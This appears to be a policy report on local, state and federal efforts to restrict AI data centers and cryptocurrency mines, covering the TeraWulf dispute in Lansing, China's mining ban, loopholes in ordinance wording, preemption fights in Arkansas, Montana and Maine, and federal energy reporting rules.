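By early December the town had not announced whether the protest qualified. *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026) reported that TeraWulf had redrawn the project as one building of about 332,000 square feet and aimed to submit new plans in February. The project was still planned for up to about 300 megawatts. *TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests* (2026) reported that the company was suing the town over public records and had separately threatened to sue over the ban.

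### China's miners move or hide

The largest test of how miners respond to a ban came in China in 2021. In May the central government called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and over the next few weeks several provinces ordered mines to close. In September the authorities declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal and barred new mines.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, estimated each country's share of the network's computing power:

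| Date | China's share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | about 75% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

Much of the decline came before the ban, so the ban cannot explain all of it. The reported fall to zero is also doubtful. Cambridge located miners from the internet addresses that a few mining pools recorded, and a miner can route its traffic through another country. A fifth of the world's mining is unlikely to have left China in June and come back in September. The researchers thought it more likely that many miners had kept working in secret behind foreign addresses, and became less careful once the ban had been in force for a while.

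The others mostly left, and the United States became the largest mining country. The network's total computing power fell by about half between May and July 2021 and recovered by around the end of the year. China had hosted nearly half of the world's mining, so its ban set the industry back by roughly half a year. The effect was larger inside China, where mining fell by more than half even by the later figures.

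Miners could move that quickly because their machines are portable. AI chips are portable too, but the buildings for them are not, and a new grid connection can take years. A country that shut down running AI data centers would probably delay their owners longer than China delayed its miners. American moratoria mostly stop projects that are still being planned, which are much easier to move. When Singapore paused new data centers, the big cloud companies invested in neighboring countries.

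There is little evidence about where mining companies went after American restrictions. Nobody seems to have tracked the miners that New York and Washington utilities turned away, and many had probably applied to several utilities at once. Coinmint is a partial exception. In June 2018, less than three months after Plattsburgh stopped new mines, the company announced a much larger one in a former aluminum smelter in Massena, also in northern New York. It may have planned that move before the ban, and it kept its Plattsburgh mines, but this is the kind of shift between towns that Benetton and colleagues expected.

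Towns around Lansing have tried to avoid becoming operators' next choice. Neighboring Dryden, which won the right to zone out gas drilling, banned data centers and cryptocurrency mines in February 2026. *Dryden bans data centers outright* (2026) attributes the decision partly to the dispute in Lansing. Danby followed in April. Town of Ulysses' *Proposed Definitions to Amend Ulysses Town Code* (2026) and a draft moratorium from the Town of Enfield (2026) also cover both uses.

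These bans may block few projects. Danby's supervisor said the town was an unlikely site anyway because its access to power is "constrained," according to 607NewsNow's *Danby amends zoning code to address data centers*. TeraWulf chose Lansing for its old power plant, which few towns have. A company that wants that much power is more likely to look in another state. TeraWulf already has approval for up to 482 megawatts in Kentucky, but it was pursuing both sites at once, so the Kentucky project does not show that Lansing drove the company away.

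### Which wording is hardest to escape?

A rule can define its target by what the computers do, by the equipment in the building, or by how much electricity the site uses. Officials have tried all three, sometimes combining several in one law.

A rule that restricts a narrow function, such as proof-of-work mining, covers almost nothing by mistake but stops applying to a site that converts to another use. A broader rule, such as one on processing digital data, still applies after a conversion, but it could also cover ordinary businesses, because nearly all of them store and process data. The usual remedy is to cover only sites where data processing is the main use. A company could respond by claiming a different main use, as TeraWulf did with its laboratory, but that claim is hard to believe for a building full of servers.

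Canterbury, New Hampshire, shows why the words "primary use" matter. The first draft of its ordinance (Town of Canterbury, 2025) covered any building "or portion thereof" designed to house servers, networking equipment or data storage. Read literally, that would include a school's server closet and perhaps a home office. By February 2026 the planning board had rewritten it to cover places whose primary use is handling digital data "for commercial or third-party purposes," and explained that the ordinance should not restrict personal computers or typical home businesses. However, the new wording might not cover a university that trained AI models for its own research.

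Equipment definitions also go out of date. The Sanders bill covers large sites with at least 20 kilowatts per rack or liquid-cooled hardware. A developer could avoid this definition by spreading its chips over more racks and cooling them with air, though this would take more space and reduce speed somewhat. The definition would also cover more ordinary cloud data centers as they adopt high-power racks or liquid cooling.

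Electric load is harder to disguise, because a data center cannot do much computing without drawing a lot of power. New York's rate for dense users, Rider A, applies above 300 kilowatts and 250 kilowatt-hours per square foot per year. If TeraWulf's Lansing building ran at 300 megawatts all year, it would use about 7,900 kilowatt-hours per square foot, more than 30 times the density threshold. To get below that threshold at the same load, the company would need 10.5 million square feet of floor, or about 240 acres, on a site of about 183 acres.

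An operator can still stay just under a megawatt threshold or split one project into several. Splitting a 300-megawatt project to avoid a 50-megawatt rule would take at least seven sites, which is awkward but possible for a company with enough land and grid connections. Avoiding a 300-kilowatt rule would take more than a thousand sites, so low thresholds are much harder to escape. A load rule also has to count behind-the-meter power, or a developer could build its own gas plant and report a small draw from the grid.

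A load rule can mistakenly catch other heavy users, such as factories and cold-storage warehouses. Rider A mostly avoids this because few of them use enough power per square foot to reach its threshold. Danby instead combined load with function. Guavy's *Danby Town Board Bans Data Centers and Crypto Mines*, an AI-written news summary, gives the limit as half a megawatt-hour a day for digital storage and operations, which is meant to spare small businesses. That is an average of about 21 kilowatts, enough to run roughly 40 ordinary servers around the clock, but a single modern AI rack can exceed it.

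Town of Scipio's *Local Law No. 3 of 2026* (2026) shows what can go wrong when a town borrows definitions without fitting them together. Scipio, north of Lansing, adopted Rider A's two limits but joined them with "or" instead of "and," so any equipment that exceeds either one counts as commercial cryptocurrency mining. A dairy plant that averaged more than 300 kilowatts would meet that definition, but the moratorium would not apply to it because the clause that imposes the moratorium never uses the term. That clause covers data centers, cryptocurrency data mines and "accessory" data centers, the last of which could include a server room at a bank or clinic. The law also gives its length as twelve months in one place and nine in another, so a developer could dispute when it ends.

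Scipio's law and Ulysses's draft law both define a cryptocurrency mine as a land use distinct from a data center. An owner who turns a mine into an AI data center has changed the use of the land, which gives the town a reason to review it. If a town puts both in one category, as Canterbury does, the owner of a mine that predates the ban could argue that AI computing merely continues the existing use.

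| Wording | Example | Way out | Caught by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow function | New York's 2022 proof-of-work law | Run AI or other computing instead | Very little |
| Broad function | Canterbury's second draft | Claim another main use, or a category the code already allows | Ordinary cloud and business data centers |
| Equipment | The Sanders bill's rack and cooling tests | Spread out the chips and cool them with air | Ordinary cloud data centers; server closets if the wording is loose |
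| Load | Rider A | Stay below the threshold or split the site | Factories and warehouses, unless the rule also tests density |

A rule is probably hardest to escape if it defines the restricted use broadly, sets a low load threshold and counts power made on site. Plattsburgh's 2026 draft law comes close, with a threshold of 300 kilowatts. A company could not avoid it by switching from mining to AI, and could not do much AI computing below the threshold. But the law would also block a modest data center serving local hospitals or businesses, unless the city made an exception, and it could not stop a company from building outside Plattsburgh.

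## Can industry get the restrictions blocked or overridden?

The mining industry could not stop New York's moratorium, but the moratorium shrank a great deal before it passed. The next year Arkansas and Montana limited local governments' power to restrict mines, but Arkansas removed most of that protection nine months after it took effect. In 2026 Maine's governor vetoed a pause on data centers because it would have stopped one project. AI companies have more money than miners had, but they face wider opposition. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to override state AI laws.

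### New York's bill shrank before it passed

Anna Kelles's bill began as a three-year moratorium on all Bitcoin mining, according to the news site New York Focus. It failed in 2021. The Block's *The crypto industry mobilizes in New York over mining moratorium* (2022) reported that the electrical workers' union had been critical in stopping it. In April 2022, the Assembly passed a two-year version that covered only mines at fossil-fuel plants.

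That change took most of the industry out of the bill. New York Focus found that only two of the state's dozen or so mines ran on fossil fuels. Five more large projects, which could together draw nearly 750 megawatts, were waiting to connect to the grid or had just won approval, and those still waiting planned to use mostly hydropower. TeraWulf's chief executive, Paul Prager, wrote on Twitter that the company's plans had "anticipated policy and legislative efforts like this." Kelles may have narrowed the bill to win votes, or because idle gas plants worried her most, but opponents gained more from that change than from anything they did afterward.

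Mining companies kept fighting a bill that exempted nearly all of them. New York Focus suggested that they feared the environmental study, which could supply evidence for wider limits. Kristin Smith of the Blockchain Association told The Block that a win in New York would make other states "think twice before engaging." But the head of Gem Mining, which had no sites in New York, said he didn't think the moratorium was "a big deal at all."

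State records give some idea of the money involved:

| Who | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Greenidge, on lobbying in New York | $181,000 | 2021 |
| All cryptocurrency interests, on lobbying in New York | Nearly $1 million | January to August 2022 |
| Part of that total spent after the bill had passed | More than $200,000 | Summer 2022 |
| Blockchain Association's share of the total | $225,000 | January to August 2022 |
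| Kristin Smith, to Governor Hochul's campaign | $5,000 | May 2022 |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) described a $1.5 million campaign in Albany that winter, but the campaign aimed to shape all the state's cryptocurrency rules. TechYes (2022) added that Hochul had reportedly received $40,000 from the chief executive of a company that mined in a former aluminum plant. Coinmint's site in Massena fits that description.

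Unions were divided over the bill. A lobbyist for the electrical workers spoke against it at a rally in Albany in May 2022, alongside Assemblymember Clyde Vanel. Greenidge said it had grown from 22 to 48 full-time employees in two years and paid more than twice the county's average wage. The healthcare workers' union 1199SEIU, one of the most influential in the state, replied that New Yorkers got "no public benefit" from giving so much energy to private investors.

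The state Senate passed the bill on June 3, 2022, and Hochul signed it on November 22, two weeks after she won a close election. Kelles had predicted that Hochul would not decide until after the election, and environmental advocates suspected that she was delaying to avoid losing cryptocurrency supporters. Their suspicion is plausible but hard to prove, since New York governors often sign bills at the end of the year.

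The moratorium covered only permit applications filed after it took effect, so the wait gave anyone planning a plant like Greenidge an extra five and a half months to apply. Nobody seems to have done so, but in a better year for Bitcoin, several plants could have avoided the moratorium this way.

### Laws that stop towns from singling out mines

Preemption occurs when a state law displaces a local law, or a federal law displaces a state law. Right-to-mine laws use it to bar localities or utilities from singling out cryptocurrency mines. The Satoshi Action Fund, a Bitcoin advocacy group, wrote a model bill for states to copy. Earthjustice's *State Legislation Alert*, which warns legislators against the bill, lists a ban on local zoning and noise rules among its provisions. The Satoshi Action Fund has since renamed the bill from "Right to Mine" to "Blockchain Basics."

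Arkansas passed its version, Act 851, in April 2023. Under the act, a local government could not

- impose a requirement on a mine that did not also apply to data centers;
- rezone land with the intent or effect of discriminating against a mine;
- limit the noise of mining at home, except through its general noise rules.

In return, miners accepted a condition in the Arkansas General Assembly's *HB1799* (2023) that required them to operate without causing "stress" on a utility's power plants or transmission lines.

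Montana Legislature's *An Act Generally Revising Cryptocurrency Laws* (2023), which took effect on May 2, 2023, contains the same rule against treating mines more strictly than data centers. It also bars local governments from keeping mines out of industrial zones and lets any mine already operating continue "regardless of any change in zoning or regulations." The statute therefore settles whether an existing mine has a vested right, which a town in New York has to work out.

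Montana also forbids its utility commission to set unduly discriminatory rates for miners, meaning rates substantially different from those of similar industrial customers "after accounting for the cost of service." Miners can therefore be charged more if they cost more to serve. New York's Rider A, which charges dense users for the extra power a utility buys on their behalf, would probably be allowed. Grant County's higher rate would be harder to defend, because it was based partly on the risk that miners might leave.

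Missoula County had required new cryptocurrency mines to supply their own new renewable power. Under the 2023 right-to-mine law, the county could not keep that condition for mines alone, but it could apply it to all data centers, and its rules now cover both. The county's 2026 pause on data centers would conflict with the law if it also kept mines out of industrial zones, but the right to mine does not protect an AI data center on the same land.

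### Arkansas changes its mind

Blockworks' *Time is running out for Arkansas locals to pass crypto mining noise* reported that Arkansas counties rushed to adopt noise limits in the weeks before Act 851 took effect on August 1, 2023. Many rural counties had no noise limits. The public radio station KUAF (2023) explained that a county without a noise ordinance could not write one after a mine arrived. The act's text was slightly less strict, since a limit on every noisy business would have treated mines and data centers alike. But a county that wrote its first noise rule because of a mine risked a lawsuit.

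After DeWitt residents complained about a mine owned by Jones Digital, Arkansas County passed noise limits in July 2023 and replaced them in October. The company sued on November 1. On November 20 a federal judge partly granted its request for an injunction, which kept local officials from enforcing the limits, according to Protos' *Loud Arkansas crypto mine wins legal battle to stay loud*. The two sides settled the case with a consent decree on May 1, 2024.

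The state changed the law two days later. The Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 174 of the Fiscal Session* (2024) gave noise, water use and "massive power consumption" as reasons for emergency action. It deleted most of the list above, including the requirement to treat mines like data centers. Localities could again regulate mines as long as their rules did not conflict with state or federal law. Mines averaging more than one megawatt needed a permit from the state's Oil and Gas Commission, which could fine violators up to $5,000 a day.

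Under Arkansas's permit rule, existing mines could keep running while the commission considered their applications but had to stop if it refused. In New York, Greenidge kept mining for more than three years after the state refused to renew its permit.

Arkansas kept some protections for miners. Ark. Code § 14-1-605 still requires localities to follow the normal procedure when they rezone a mine's land and bars the state utility commission from setting unreasonably discriminatory rates for miners.

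### The ownership limits go to court

Act 174 also banned anyone linked to certain countries, including China, from owning any share of a mine. Existing owners had a year to sell. Senator Josh Bryant, who sponsored a companion bill, told a committee that the state was "going to ask" mines owned by foreign adversaries "to leave." The previous autumn, he had defended Act 851 by arguing that mines would still have to follow local regulations.

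Jones Digital, by then renamed Jones Eagle, sued again. Its manager, Qimin "Jimmy" Chen, is an American citizen who was born in China and came to the United States as a child in 2003. The state had been investigating the company under an older law on foreign ownership of land. In *Jones Eagle LLC v. Wes Ward* (2024), Judge Kristine Baker of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas barred the state from enforcing either law against the company. She found that federal law on foreign investment and arms exports probably preempted both.

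In May 2025 Baker extended the protection in a case brought by the Arkansas Cryptomining Association. She did not decide whether the law also violated due process and equal protection, according to OK Energy Today's *Judge rules against Arkansas’ crypto mining law* (2025). Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders promised to appeal, and said in Arkansas Business' *Crypto Mining Lawsuit Sparks Debate Over Regulation & Ownership* that she was proud to have kicked a Chinese-owned company off the state's farmland.

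The Eighth Circuit appeals court heard the Jones Eagle appeal in January 2026. KTLO's *Federal Appeals Court weighs Arkansas laws on foreign land ownership and crypto* (2026) reported that the judges asked whether the company had sued too early, since the state's investigation was still open.

Arkansas is a poor example of an industry defeating regulation in court. The mining companies won their second and third cases mainly because the state had regulated who could own a mine, which touches on foreign policy. An ordinary noise limit or permit requirement would not raise that problem.

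### From a right to mine to a right to compute

The sponsor of Montana's mining law, D. Zolnikov, later wrote a much broader one. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects the private ownership and use of "computational resources," which include hardware, software and infrastructure. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind. The act requires government actions that restrict such use to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Permits and administrative practices count as government actions, so a zoning pause on data centers could count as one too.

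This test is much harder to meet than the rational-basis test that courts usually apply to zoning. The act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that the government cannot protect by less restrictive means. A county that paused data centers because of noise would have to explain why a decibel limit would not be enough. A county that paused them to study them, as many have, might be unable to meet the test.

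But the act names several interests that qualify, including preventing or ending nuisances "created by physical datacenter infrastructure." Noise and fumes are typical nuisances, but higher electricity bills probably don't count. The main sentence is also badly written, so a court would have to decide whether it covers every restriction on computing or only those that infringe property or free expression.

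In August 2025, the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills, adopted a right-to-compute bill close to Montana's, according to James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*. Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* found five right-to-compute proposals in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, most of them based on the council's model.

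West Virginia took a more direct approach and barred its counties and municipalities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way," according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Legislators justified the law by citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. If every state did this, most of the restrictions recorded so far would be impossible. Arkansas's experience suggests that such laws can be hard to sustain, because the neighbors of a noisy site are also constituents of the legislators who took away the town's power to deal with it.

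### Maine's pause fails over one paper mill

In April 2026, Maine's legislature became the first in the country to pass a statewide data center moratorium, LD 307, by votes of 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate. The bill would have stopped state and municipal permits for sites of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027, while a 13-member council studied the question and reported by February 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24.

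In her veto message, Maine's governor called a moratorium "appropriate" given what large data centers had done to other states' environments and electricity rates (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). But she objected that the bill did not exempt a $550 million project in Jay, a town in her home county whose paper mill had closed in 2023. She expected the project to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The town had worked on it for two years after earlier plans for the site failed, and it already had several permits.

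Mills had asked legislators for the exemption and they had refused. The town, the Franklin County commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce all wrote to her supporting it. On the other side, the advocacy group Our Power helped organize nearly 6,880 letters from the public, according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). The group's director, Seth Berry, called the concern about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse." Mills was then trailing Graham Platner in the Democratic primary for the Senate, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. The veto seemed unlikely to win her votes from Democrats who wanted the pause.

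The legislature sustained the veto the following week. An override needs two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone had voted as they did the first time, supporters would have been two votes short in the Senate and 15 short in the House.

Mills signed an executive order the same day to set up the council without the pause (Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*). New York's miners wanted roughly this in 2022, when they hoped Hochul would sign a rival bill for a two-year study. Maine will get its recommendations, but developers can apply for permits in the meantime and may acquire vested rights before any rules exist.

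The legislators had a reasonable case for refusing. An exemption for one town makes it harder to turn away the next, and other Maine towns have lost mills too. But by refusing, they lost the whole bill, when they could have had a pause with one exemption. New York's mining moratorium, which became law, exempted every mine already operating. Its supporters gave up on stopping Greenidge, the mine that had caused the trouble, in order to stop others.

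The veto shows the value of local allies. Nothing Mills wrote suggests that a technology company persuaded her. The request came from officials of a town that needed the tax revenue. The law firm McGuireWoods drew a similar lesson in *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026), which advises developers to approach legislators before anyone files a bill, take part in study commissions, and recruit unions, utilities and host-community leaders. The firm sells this kind of help, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

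It also lists what had happened to similar bills by May 1:

| State | Proposal | Result by May 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Pause on final local approvals until grid backlogs clear, or until July 2028 | Defeated |
| New Hampshire | One-year statewide pause | Voted down |
| South Dakota | Two moratorium bills | Both failed |
| Georgia | Statewide moratorium, and a separate pause with a study | Session ended without either |
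| Oklahoma | Pause of several years on sites above 100 megawatts | Missed the deadline |
| Maryland | Emergency moratorium | Had a hearing but did not advance |
| Vermont | Pause on AI data centers above 100 megawatts until July 2030 | In committee |
| South Carolina | No state or local approvals until 2028 | In committee |

Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, while Maine has only nine. A pause is easier to pass where few businesses and workers depend on the industry, but New Hampshire and South Dakota show that this does not guarantee passage. Oregon enacted a milder measure, a one-year halt to a standard property tax break for new data centers.

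New York's freeze faced no veto, because Hochul imposed it herself by executive order.

### Can Washington override the states?

Congress could end most of these disputes with a statute. It came closest in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, published by Center for American Progress Action, the advocacy arm of a liberal think tank, argues that the moratorium would also have blocked local limits on AI data centers. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the moratorium, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1.

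Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill, but that attempt also failed. Matsui (2025) and other members had warned congressional leaders in a letter against reviving an idea that the Senate had just heavily rejected.

President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 asking for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws. The Regulatory Review explains that the proposed law would not preempt state data center rules, but that the order also tells federal agencies to look for funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws," with no exemption for data center rules. The Center for American Progress points out that adding such an exemption would have been easy.

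An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so New York's freeze does not depend on how anyone reads the exemption. The funding clause could still put pressure on the state. But an agency that wanted to punish New York would have to argue that a rule about 50-megawatt loads is an "AI law," which is a weak claim because the freeze applies to any large data center. The case would be easier to make against a state version of the Sanders bill, if one existed, because that bill is meant to slow AI.

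The administration's later *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* called for faster construction of AI infrastructure and again asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would preempt them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* described the draft as facing "daunting odds." More than 200 state legislators from 42 states and both parties signed a letter against preemption, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to start again.

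If a preemption law passed, its effect on siting would depend on its definitions and on how towns had written their own rules. North Tonawanda's moratorium names AI processing, which stopped Digihost from converting its mine but would also make the moratorium easier for a federal AI statute to preempt. A rule based only on electric load or noise would be safer, since it applies whatever the computers are doing. Towns may therefore want to leave AI out of the text, define their restrictions by load, and give electricity bills or noise as the reason, much as California defended its nuclear moratorium on grounds of cost.

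### Money, allies and voters

The AI industry has more money than the miners did and spends it on national politics. Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by AI interests, campaigns for federal preemption and has targeted Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member running for Congress. Nathan Leamer, who runs its advocacy arm, said it would accept preemption without new federal consumer protections, arguing that existing laws on fraud and product liability are enough (BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*). The preemption debate is mostly about state laws on AI products, however, and developers themselves still have to persuade a town board that is voting on a noise ordinance.

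Miners and data center developers share some allies. The electrical workers' union helped stop Kelles's first bill, and the head of the plumbers' union attacked Hochul's 2026 order. Building a data center employs far more people than building a mine, so the building trades have more at stake. Data center developers also have more support from state governments, 38 of which offer them some kind of tax incentive. The miners' best allies outside New York were legislators who liked Bitcoin, and in Arkansas that support did not last.

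Public opposition is stronger too. Gallup found in 2026 that 70% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, according to McGuireWoods, which also counted moratorium bills in at least 15 states. The Regulatory Review gives an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $156 billion of projects in 2025. McGuireWoods cites $64 billion. Neither figure separates blocked projects from delayed ones, and some of the delayed projects will have moved to other sites.

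The opposition also crosses party lines. Florida's Republican governor proposed letting local governments prohibit data centers, according to WilmerHale's *State Regulation of Data Centers* (2026). Local officials have also fought mines or data centers in Arkansas and Texas, both Republican states. This makes a sweeping federal override harder to pass, since members of Congress from either party could have to defend it to towns that lost their say over nearby facilities.

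Gallup asked about local construction, though, and a person can oppose a nearby data center without wanting less AI. A developer can answer many of these objections by paying for its own power, building somewhere quieter or choosing a town like Jay that wants the project. A county worried about noise and bills would then get most of what it asked for, but Sanders would lose much of the support he needs for a national halt.

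## Can officials find facilities and enforce the rules?

Officials could usually find large cryptocurrency mines, but they rarely knew how much power the mines used. In 2024 the federal government ordered miners to report their electricity use, but it dropped the order within a month. Federal agencies are now writing reporting rules for data centers. These rules should produce better figures on electricity, but they will reveal little about what the computers are doing, which matters most for restricting AI training.

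### Counting mines from news reports

New York's environmental department lacked the information to confirm whether the 11 mines in its draft impact study used proof-of-work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the draft put their total demand at about 7.7 terawatt-hours a year, including 1.6 from on-site generators. The on-site figure looks calculated rather than metered, because the two gas plants known to power mines have a combined capacity of about 167 megawatts and would generate 1.5 terawatt-hours a year if they never stopped.

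The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects the country's energy statistics, had the same trouble nationally. Its *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity in 2023. EIA took Cambridge University's estimate of the whole Bitcoin network's consumption, 67 to 240 terawatt-hours, and assigned 38% of it to the United States. That share dated from January 2022, and miners can disguise where they are.

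The analysts also tried counting mines one by one, using trade publications, company accounts, news articles and miners' replies to letters from Congress. They found 137 facilities and learned the maximum demand of 101 of them, totaling 10,275 megawatts. A few mines had suggested that they ran at about 80% of capacity, so the agency applied that rate to all 101 and estimated that they used 70 terawatt-hours a year. The analysts knew both the location and the capacity of only 52 sites.

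Mines are hard to count because they range from a single computer to a warehouse and owners move them to find cheaper power. Grist's *Bitcoin mining uses a lot of energy* reports that small mines often need no local permit, while private contracts with utilities often hide how much electricity large mines use.

The EIA could monitor mines at power plants more easily, because plants report how much they generate. It tracked five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania where miners had moved in. The plants' combined output rose sharply from 2021, and a growing share of it was used on site. New York's moratorium covered this kind of mine, which also needs an air permit and was therefore the easiest kind to monitor.

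### The federal survey that lasted a month

Federal law lets the EIA demand information from any company engaged in "major energy consumption," according to Grist. Democrats in Congress had been asking since 2022 for miners to disclose their energy use. Normally an agency must publish a proposed survey, take comments for 60 days, then get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It can skip the comment period if waiting is reasonably likely to harm the public.

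The EIA applied for emergency approval of its survey on January 24, 2024, and the budget office granted it two days later. According to Rowe (2024), the form, EIA-862, went to 82 mining companies. They had to file by February 23 and then monthly until July. In *U.S. Energy Information Administration Announces It Will Require Cryptocurrency Mining Companies*, Earthjustice welcomed the survey as a turning point for an industry "largely invisible to U.S. regulators."

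On February 22, the day before the first deadline, the trade association Texas Blockchain Council and the mining company Riot Platforms sued in federal court in Waco. Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) quotes their complaint about "contrived and self-inflicted urgency." They also accused the agency of giving in to political pressure.

The EIA offered to enforce nothing before March 25, but Judge Alan Albright wanted a binding order. In U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024), issued on February 23, he stopped the survey for 14 days. He gave two main reasons:

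- The agency had estimated that the form took 30 minutes, while the plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours on it. After reading the form, Albright called the estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading."
- The agency's reasons for an emergency probably fell "far short" of what the law requires.

The plaintiffs' estimate of 40 hours may also be high, since companies preparing a lawsuit would probably take more care over a form than others. But Albright's second reason did not depend on the estimate. The EIA had proposed a regular three-year version of the survey on February 9, with comments open until April 9, so the emergency version would have saved the agency only a few months.

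The EIA withdrew the survey on February 26, and the two sides settled on March 1. Under their *Notice of Agreement* (2024), the agency would destroy any answers it had received and use the ordinary procedure if it surveyed miners again. The government paid $2,199.45 in legal costs and admitted no wrongdoing. The companies remained free to challenge a later survey. Albright closed the case the same day in the *Agreed Order Halting Survey* (2024).

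The case never tested the EIA's basic power to question miners, because Albright had objected to the shortcut. Later that year the agency announced a second attempt, with public comment, according to Earthjustice's *U.S. Energy Information Administration to Advance New Survey*. But the Congressional Research Service found that by April 2026 the agency had not tried again to collect data from the industry. The settlement does not account for the delay, since it still allowed the agency to use the ordinary process.

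### Reporting rules for data centers

The EIA has been more careful with data centers. In March 2026 it started voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington State and the Northern Virginia area, where EIA (2026) had identified 196 companies running data centers. Its administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Reuters that the pilots would build "a patchwork quilt" of information before a main survey (Kearney). Abbey wrote to Senator Elizabeth Warren in April that the agency planned to take public comment and then make the main survey mandatory (EIA (2026)).

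On November 27, the EIA proposed sending a new form, EIA-872, each year to data centers whose computing equipment is designed to draw at least 1 megawatt, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency expects 1,400 responses that take almost nine hours each, a much more believable figure than the 30 minutes it estimated for miners. The notice does not settle whether companies would have to answer. Comments close on January 26, 2027.

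The survey will be of little use to a town looking for a particular site, because the EIA would publish only combined figures. It also might not cover mines. The pilots defined a data center as a building, or a marked-off part of one, that mainly houses servers and related equipment, and a mining company could argue that its containers do not fit this definition.

Other new rules require utilities to do the reporting. The Taiwanese business news outlet 商傳媒 reported in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) that a bill Congress passed on December 1 would make the EIA add computing sites to Form 861, which utilities already file every year. This appears to be the energy permitting bill covered in Patel's *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* (2026), which reported that the bill was on its way to the president.

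| Measure | Who reports or complies | Size | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA-872 survey | Data center operators | 1 megawatt or more of computing equipment | Proposed |
| Additions to Form 861 | Utilities | Not known | Passed by Congress |
| Large-load registry | Utilities, including those in the mid-Atlantic PJM grid | Customers of 50 megawatts or more | Approved by federal energy regulators |
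| Reliability standards for computing loads | Large data centers on high-voltage lines | 50 megawatts or more | Awaiting federal approval |

Grid operators have their own reasons for wanting this information. *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026) reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the reliability standards, issued its rarest level of alert in May 2026 because of the way data centers draw power. National forecasts still rely on models. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers will use between 9.5% and 15.3% of US electricity in 2030, based on planned equipment shipments rather than readings at the sites.

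A registry of 50-megawatt customers would suit New York's 2026 order, which uses the same threshold. The state's grid operator has also required large electricity users to submit data since 2022, so officials should have little trouble finding the sites the order covers. Plattsburgh's draft law would cover sites starting at 300 kilowatts, and the city's utility would have to find them.

### Finding a mine through its meter

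An electric utility knows more than any other public body about who uses power, because it meters every customer. The average American home uses about 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year. A Whatsminer M50S, a common mining machine, draws 3.3 kilowatts around the clock, or about 28,700 kilowatt-hours a year. Five of them in a garage would use about as much electricity as 13 average homes.

A mine's pattern of electricity use also helps identify it. A household's use rises in the evening and changes with the weather, while a mine's jumps on the day the owner plugs in the machines and then stays almost flat. A utility that has stopped accepting new mines, as Chelan County's did in 2018, can search its records for this pattern without sending anyone out. Cold stores and indoor cannabis farms can show similar patterns, although growers turn the lights off for part of each day. A match therefore gives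 the utility a reason to visit but doesn't prove that the customer is mining.

A utility's power over a customer who mines cryptocurrency usually comes from the service contract. The utility can charge the mining rate, bill the customer for a transformer that the machines have overloaded, or cut off service if the customer has broken the contract. A zoning office would have to start a code enforcement case, which takes longer and gives the owner more chances to appeal. Under New York's Rider A, a utility does not have to prove what the customer is doing.

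None of this works for a site that generates its own electricity, because the utility's meter may show almost nothing. Officials have to rely on air permits and reports from the power plant instead.

### Why noise limits were hard to apply in Granbury

Neighbors can hear a noisy mine, so officials don't need a survey to find it, but they do have to prove that it breaks a limit. For the mine near Granbury, in Hood County, Texas, officials have to rely on the state's disorderly conduct law, which presumes that a noise is unreasonable only if it exceeds 85 decibels after an officer or magistrate has warned the person responsible.

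Every 10-decibel increase means ten times the sound power. If the county-funded study's figure of about 60 decibels was right, the mine could put out about 300 times as much sound power and still comply with that limit.

Measurements also depend on what is running at the time. The mine shares its site with a 1,115-megawatt gas plant, so a microphone at the fence can pick up both. Noise meters usually give less weight to low-pitched sound, and some residents have complained about vibrations as well as fan noise.

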